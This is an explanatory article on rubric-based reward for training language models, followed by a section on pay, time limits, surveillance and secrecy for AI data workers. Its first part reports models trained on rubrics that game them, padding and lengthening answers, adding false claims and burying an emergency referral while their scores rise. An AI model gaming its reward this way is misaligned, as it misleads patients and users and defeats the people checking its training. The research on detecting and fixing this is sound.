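About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. Responses nearly tripled in length. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble, and *RubricHub*'s method of studying good responses for criteria to add may have made the imbalance worse.

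Longer responses also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. As the model met more of the content criteria, the number of false claims rose, so a patient who read the whole answer would see more errors. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria the model met.

The judges without rubrics were not entirely neutral, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response. This probably widened the gap in the overall ratings. On HealthBench's prompts, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers ran each training set-up only once and describe the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline as a correlation.

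### When one criterion makes up for another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, in which a response that misses the decision that matters can make up the points on easier criteria. The study trained Qwen3-4B, another small Chinese model, on medical rubrics from the same collection and scored it on "coverage" and "appropriateness". Coverage was its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness was its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required the response not to bury the referral in text.

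In ProRubric, the study's remedy, an AI model sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. A response earns a group's points only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the group's points whatever else the response contains.

In the lawyer's rubric, the request for the $900 and the evidence could form one group worth 8 points, and the reply date could form a second group worth 2. The false accusation about the cleaning charge would become the first group's failure clause.

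| Letter | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the $900 and cites the photos | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cites the photos and gives a reply date, but never asks for the money | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Response F: only asks for the $900 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Response E: asks for the $900 and cites the photos, but accuses the landlord | 0.40 | 0 |

Grouping takes most of the points away from the letter that omits the request for money. But it also ranks Response F below that letter, even though F includes the request. A badly chosen group can therefore create a new ranking error, and scores of zero give the model less to learn from.

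The study then changed one thing at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria count more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not reworded | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
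| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the scores causes part of the loss. Shorter responses recovered almost none of it. In medicine, ProRubric did no better than the much simpler method of having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score. It had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

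ProRubric remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so extra material still earns points, and ProRubric's responses were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Two AI judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether it improved on the untrained model. Grouping doesn't explain most of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues may also be right about omissions.

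The damage also depends on the subject and on how strongly training optimizes for the rubric score. In creative and other writing, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one. Supervised fine-tuning on responses that had each scored highest of six on a rubric raised appropriateness in medicine to 66.3, although the model did worse on two exam-style tests. The rubrics were good enough for choosing among ordinary responses, but they failed when the model could learn to exploit their gaps over hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

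### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't cover a fault that appears only after training starts. Rezaei and colleagues therefore had an AI model compare responses from the current version of the chatbot with those from an earlier version, and turn the differences into about eight extra criteria per prompt. Suppose a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires only that the response mention limewater turning milky. A response that also includes an irrelevant fact about acids gets full marks. If the AI model compares it with a response that leaves the fact out, it can add a criterion against padding.

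People wrote the original rubrics in this experiment, so it also shows what happens without machine-written ones. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by an AI model | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
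| Human rubrics plus new criteria during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human rubrics beat machine-written ones on the plain win rate, but neither did better than no training once the test corrected for length. The updated rubrics still gave a small gain after the correction. Human rubrics brought modest improvements on other tests in the study, so length doesn't explain all of their effect.

New criteria can also be penalties. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports, and the model began to include irrelevant computer code. The system added criteria that penalized the code, and responses containing it became less common than in training with a fixed rubric.

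Criteria can also become less useful during training, because a criterion can't distinguish between responses that all get full credit on it. *RARE* (2026) compared eight of a model's responses to each prompt and found that all eight got full credit on more and more of the original criteria as training went on. The study then trained two copies of the model from the same point for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with a revised version. The copy trained with the revised rubric wrote better video scripts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises rubrics between stages of training, clarifying ambiguous criteria and giving more weight to those the model keeps failing. It also pairs each prompt with a copy in which one important fact is different. For example, if the tenant's carpet were eight months old instead of eight years, the same letter should no longer earn full marks.

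Updating a rubric has its own risks. Shan and Shao warn that the rubric and the model can shape each other in a feedback loop, and that the criteria can drift from their original purpose. The system also depends on whichever model writes the updates.

A simpler method leaves the rubric's wording unchanged. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the summary contains. With random omissions, that trick earns points only some of the time. Late in training, a stronger judge gave an eight-billion-parameter science model an average of 57.4 when it was trained with half the criteria left out, against 50.4 with the full rubric. In medicine the gain was smaller,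 from 28.2 to 30.1. The best scores reached at any point were much closer, so most of the benefit came from slowing the later decline. A developer who knew when to stop training could get much of that benefit without changing the reward.

### Advice for rubric writers

The best-tested advice is to attack a rubric before anyone trains on it. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test rubrics with deliberately bad responses, as Tkachenko and colleagues did, and repair them, repeating the process for up to seven rounds. One early rubric gave full marks to a response that named Paris as the capital of France but said it was in Asia. Another required a definition of convergence without specifying what counted as correct, so a wrong definition passed. The repaired rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics the same model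 wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

A quicker check is to edit a decent response and see how its score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with 300 medical answers. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The lawyer could likewise remove the request for the $900 from a good letter, and if the score barely drops, the rubric needs work.

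Giving important criteria more weight didn't help in either experiment that tried a version of it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria and found no benefit. In *Rubric Dropout*, shifting weight towards the criteria that best separate the current responses did slightly worse than leaving the weights alone. That study also found it better to drop near-duplicate criteria together, since any copy left in keeps rewarding the same trick. This suggests that writers should merge duplicates, though the study didn't test that.

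Some evidence supports penalties. Penalties reduced the stray code in *DR Tulu*, but ProRubric's failure clauses added only about two points of appropriateness, no more than the usual variation between training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest trying extra penalties next.

Their three kinds of error also support limiting each criterion to one requirement. A criterion should specify exactly what the response must state, rather than use a phrase like "discusses wear", and should use "including" only when one example is enough. They did not retrain a model on rubrics reworded this way.

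Separate criteria can still be scored as a group. The judge could give a verdict on each one, and a program could then award the group's points only if the response meets them all. ProRubric instead asks the judge for one verdict on a paragraph with several requirements, which invites the error that Mahmoud and colleagues found most often, giving credit for a criterion that is only partly met. The study did not compare the two methods.

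## 2023 to 2026: pay, time limits and secrecy, and what they do to the data

Workers need time to rewrite a vague criterion or to look up a claim before rating it. The vendor decides how much of that time to pay for, so working conditions can change what a model learns. The evidence on those conditions comes mostly from interviews, lawsuits and one survey, and their effect on the data is usually inferred.

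### From search raters to civil rights attorneys

At the start of 2023, raters who worked on Google's products through the vendor Appen got their first raise, to $14 or $14.50 an hour. They had made roughly $10 to $13 before, according to Michigan Public (2023). Vendors still hire many people at similar rates, but demand for rubrics has also brought in professionals.

For a 2026 feature in The Verge, reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"), the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, including Katya, the rubric writer at Mercor. He describes how the main vendors compete for workers with credentials. Scale AI, which supplied raters for OpenAI's first language experiments, says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI advertises that it has Supreme Court litigators. Mercor began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with tech companies, then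 switched to training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals. About 30,000 people work on its platform each week. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, began connecting its users with data work in 2025, after its ordinary job postings fell by more than 16% in a year.

Meta, which bought a stake in Scale AI in 2025, owns 49% of the company, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). The same report lists OpenAI and Google among the clients of Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. A developer that buys data from a company part-owned by a competitor has a reason to hide what it is working on.

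The professionals include people facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees with a second job, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Their pay varies widely. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a November 2025 Bloomberg article, lists rates at Mercor and Surge. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) covers newer listings.

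| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for Google through Appen, 2023 | $14 to $14.50 | Michigan Public |
| US data work, survey median, 2025 | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor, late 2025 | $21, then $16 | Dzieza |
| Contract roles advertised by Mercor, 2025 | $20 to $185 | Slashdot |
| Civil rights attorneys, 2026 | Up to $400 | EconoTimes |
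| Start-up chief executives at Surge, 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |

Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms were still recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more in November 2026. But a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor was paying out over $1.5 million a day in late 2025. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $350 each per week, or 17 hours of work at $21 an hour. The payout and headcount figures date from a few months apart, and some people earn far more than the average, such as the playwright who told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month. Still, most of the 30,000 can't be earning a full-time professional's income from Mercor.

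A specialist's credential doesn't guarantee specialist data. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then given them the same tasks as everyone else, with one exception. A business expert at Outlier said a reviewer who didn't know the subject had marked them down. Managers discouraged the expert from appealing and suggested submitting more good work to raise their average. If the expert was right, the reviewer's mistake went into the data, and the expert learned to write what a non-specialist would approve.

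Vendors also divide the work more finely than in the housing lawyer's example. One person may write a rubric, another may write the ideal response, and a third may do the grading. On what Mercor calls world-building projects, a team of professionals invents a company and produces a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts for it. A second team then looks for tasks at this company that a model can't do. Dividing the work this way lets a vendor use each specialist where needed, but the rubric writer can't test the rubric on an ideal response of their own.

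### What 160 workers reported

The largest set of figures on US conditions comes from the survey that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran from April to July 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) announced the results on September 30. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They interviewed 15 of the 160 respondents.

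TechEquity and AWU-CWA opened their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* to anyone who had done data work for AI in the United States within the previous six months. They told people on the form that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". Workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages don't describe the whole workforce. The most common employers were Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The sample includes content moderators and search raters as well as people who train chatbots, but few of the highly paid professionals in the table above.

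The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Part-time employees had a median of $14.60, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned about $21. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for waiting. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid averages $11.76 an hour.

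The survey's best-known figure is that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. "Regularly" is too strong a word, because the 87% seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never".

| How often respondents got tasks they weren't trained for | Share |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 20% |
| Several times a week | 26% |
| At least once a month | 37% |
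| Never | 13% |

So 46% had this problem every week. One GlobalLogic worker described almost no training and a required accuracy of 97%, based on documents that didn't cover the range of responses raters saw. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that three-quarters of poor work came from poor instructions, which were sometimes revised three or four times in quick succession. If instructions change halfway through a batch, the same response can win one comparison and lose another, and the reward model is trained on both results with no record of which rule applied. Agreement between raters on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 rose after the company clarified its guidelines, which supports the fact-checker's point that some bad data starts with the instructions.

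### Five minutes for an essay

Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each type of task. More than half of that group, or at least a third of all respondents, said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally. The skipped tasks are probably the longest ones, so the finished data may contain fewer careful judgments of long responses than the developer ordered.

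A former Outlier worker recalled a five-minute target for reading an essay-length response, grading it and writing feedback. A fact-checker who worked for GlobalLogic through a subcontractor also had five minutes per task. WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes per comparison, even though the model had already found and quoted the sources.

Some projects don't pay workers for time beyond the limit. A Telus worker said that a task with a five-minute limit pays for five minutes even if it takes ten. At $14 an hour, a worker who takes ten minutes to do the task carefully effectively earns $7 an hour, half as much as one who finishes in five. OpenAI's 2020 summary project had tried to avoid this incentive to rush by paying workers by the hour.

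The effect of rushing on the data depends on how raters save time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Suppose a new time limit leaves raters unable to read the responses in a third of all pairs, and nothing else changes.

| What raters do with the pairs they can't read | Agreement on those pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Read them anyway, as before | 72.6% | 72.6% |
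| Pick at random | 50% | 65% |
| Pick the longer response | 100% | 82% |

Random picks weaken the signal, but a developer that monitors agreement between raters would notice. If everyone picks the longer response, agreement goes up, so the data would look better while the reward model learned to reward length. The copying shortcut in OpenAI's first summary experiment arose under similar time pressure.

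Some tasks pay nothing if the worker doesn't finish in time. The former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave, and got no pay for an attempt that failed. At $20 an hour, someone who succeeds half the time averages $10 an hour. Paying only for success rewards people for reusing tricks they know will work. The developer then gets many examples of familiar failures and few of the rare ones, which take longer to find and may matter more.

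Rubric writers have the same problem on a larger scale. Katya's third project at Mercor was nearly identical to her first, but she also had to find prompts that the model failed, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. A retail expert told Dzieza that the target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Meanwhile, the work was getting harder. By late 2025, a linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week struggled to submit one, because the models could answer questions about even obscure theories and Indigenous languages.

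A rubric writer who runs short of time is likely to skip the trial runs first, since a rubric looks complete without them, and may then leave out penalties. This could help explain why some rubrics seldom penalise errors, though the best evidence for this pattern comes from rubrics written by AI models, which had no deadline.

Unpaid work can help keep time targets too short. Chris, a television producer who worked for Mercor, turned off the time-tracking software while he read instructions and kept working for free when he went over the target. The extra time may have improved his work, but the vendor's records would show that he finished within the target, which makes it easier to keep the target or cut it again.

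### Software that counts keystrokes

The program Chris turned off, Insightful, tracked his time to the second. It could mark time as "unproductive", which the vendor could deduct from his pay, and it displayed a prompt to check whether he was working if he hadn't typed for a few minutes. Typing is a poor measure of work that consists largely of reading, because a rater who spends four minutes checking whether a landlord's deadline applies in Ohio looks less active than one who quickly types an explanation for an uninformed choice.

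On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over Outlier's monitoring of its workers. It filed them under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). According to the Reuters report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, among other things. Researchers at the Paris-based collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Workers also have to submit identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company.

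Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). As of early November, no regulator had found wrongdoing. The contributors' agreement may not be enough, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and regulators may doubt that it is when refusing means losing the work.

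Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. The second reason has some merit, since keystroke records can show that a worker pasted in a finished answer, though not that the worker retyped one from a chatbot on a phone.

### Projects that stop overnight

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, and the project ended a few days later. Longreads reports that four platforms hired the screenwriter Ruth Fowler for a total of seven projects and dropped her from all of them between February and April 2026. Workers on Surge's platform often learn that they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks.

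Much of this comes from how developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch from a vendor, which recruits chemists. When the batch is finished, work stops while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. If the developer wants something slightly different in the next order, each task may take longer than the vendor estimated, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to hurry. The developer may also decide that it wants only organic chemists, or no more chemistry. A senior employee at one vendor told Dzieza that developers withhold information from vendors too.

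Pausing to test a batch is sensible because it stops a developer from buying thousands of examples that don't help, but it also means that people leave just as they have learned the instructions. Survey respondents had been with their current employer for a median of only one year. People also rush for work when it returns with little warning. Katya's second project announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers stopped what they were doing to complete as many as possible before the tasks ran out. The fastest workers then supply most of the data, whether or not they are the best judges.

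In November 2025, Mercor ended a job in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, saying the new project offered steadier work and higher limits on hours. Workers could find no team leaders on the new project, and Mercor had deleted the help and support channels and prevented workers from messaging one another. Questions about whether to redo old assessments filled the main channels. Unlike the raters on OpenAI's summary project, these workers had nobody to ask about unclear instructions. Each has to interpret them alone, and thousands of people will interpret them in different ways.

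### Working for "the client"

Vendors usually refer to projects by codename and to the developer only as "the client". Workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking these rules that they replace the codenames with their own when they discuss work online.

Secrecy protects a developer's plans, and hiding which model wrote a response can make a comparison fairer. But raters also need to know what the response is for. In one of Katya's projects, she judged conversations in which people, apparently from Malaysia and Vietnam, practised English with a chatbot. A reply that corrects every mistake might suit an exam course but discourage a beginner who wants to chat. Developers can explain the purpose without revealing who they are. If they don't, raters have to guess, and the reward model learns an average of their guesses.

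Secrecy also weakens workers' bargaining position, because they can't show a new vendor what they have done. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that the silence is "their pricing power", meaning the developers'. Secrecy makes the data worse too. Experience with one vendor's rubrics seldom helps a worker get a more demanding job at the next, so vendors keep training beginners.

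### When workers ask a chatbot

All the vendors forbid workers to use AI for their tasks, and some OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for doing so. Workers are more tempted to break the rule when they have less time. When the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to rework her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the prompt sounded AI-generated.

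Two experiments from 2023 estimated how many ordinary crowdworkers used language models to do their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West examined summaries from Mechanical Turk, using keystroke records and a program that recognises AI-written text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, the rate was about 30% when workers had no instructions on the subject. Asking them not to use AI and blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, while workers asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information.

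Both experiments studied general workers writing short summaries when chatbots were much weaker, so they don't show how many lawyers use a chatbot to draft a rubric in 2026. But they suggest that workers still use AI a good deal when the only measure against it is a ban, and that a reviewer can't find this use by looking for bad work.

The harm from raters using chatbots depends on the task. When a rater asks a chatbot which response is better, the developer pays human rates for an AI judgment that is labeled as human in the data. The developer can no longer use those comparisons to find out where its AI judge differs from people. When a rater has a chatbot write a demonstration, the model may learn to imitate that chatbot's wording and repeat any facts it made up. The loss could be greatest with rubrics, because *RubricBench* found that human-written rubrics were much more accurate than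 those the judge models wrote for themselves.

Developers deliberately train on AI-written comparisons and rubrics, with good results on some tasks. They know which data is AI-written and can check it accordingly. When a worker hides a chatbot's help, developers do not know to make those checks.

### Why people want the work anyway

Workers in the survey valued working from home and setting their own hours, and many wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. A third reported a disability. One rater on Google projects caught COVID three times while working on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and went back to online work to avoid catching it again. Others fitted tasks around childcare. Some made friends with colleagues they knew only online.

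The professional work can be enjoyable and pay well. Katya liked experimenting with the models and said her first project was "like having a real job". Early Mercor workers told Dzieza that the company treated them well and that they could ask human supervisors questions. People who have managed data companies said good treatment is common at first, but conditions worsen as vendors compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

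Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that the jobs are project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. In her view, many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The company also told Fowler that it gives "as much notice as possible" of changes. The reply is fair about the pauses, since developers cause many of them. It doesn't explain why workers with supposedly flexible jobs had to attend meetings, or why managers threatened to remove people who worked too slowly.

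Contractors also do much of the preparation that good data requires without pay. More than half of those in the survey received nothing for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, likewise found that Outlier's training and meetings were mostly unpaid. This gives workers a reason to skim the guidelines.

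### Contractors or employees?

In California, a worker generally counts as an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and paid rest breaks, so a vendor that couldn't show this would have to pay for much of the time workers now spend unpaid, waiting or working past a task's time limit.

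By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months, mostly in California. Surge and Scale AI had faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of "extraordinary control" over people they call contractors, and argue that this is a new kind of work, which the company teaches and which exists only on its platform. That argument bears on the third condition, because even a lawyer with an independent legal practice would hardly have an independent trade in writing Mercor's rubrics. According to one suit, a man accepted a project and then discovered that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and he risked losing access to the platform if he stopped.

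The $16 project paid less than California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't recruit in states with a higher minimum, but that people already on the project could continue at $16. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, said a vendor can respond to regulation by recruiting elsewhere. That is easier when the work is tagging videos than when it is reviewing a California lease, so stronger rules might protect specialists before they protect the lowest-paid workers.

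The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. It covers online tasks as well as driving and delivery. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms also may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person isn't working. Workers in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, because it takes effect through national laws.

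The directive also requires that a human make any decision to suspend or close an account, and that the platform give written reasons. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and several described automated messages with no explanation. Others never learned why reviewers had rejected their work, and one of them asked how anyone could improve without knowing that.
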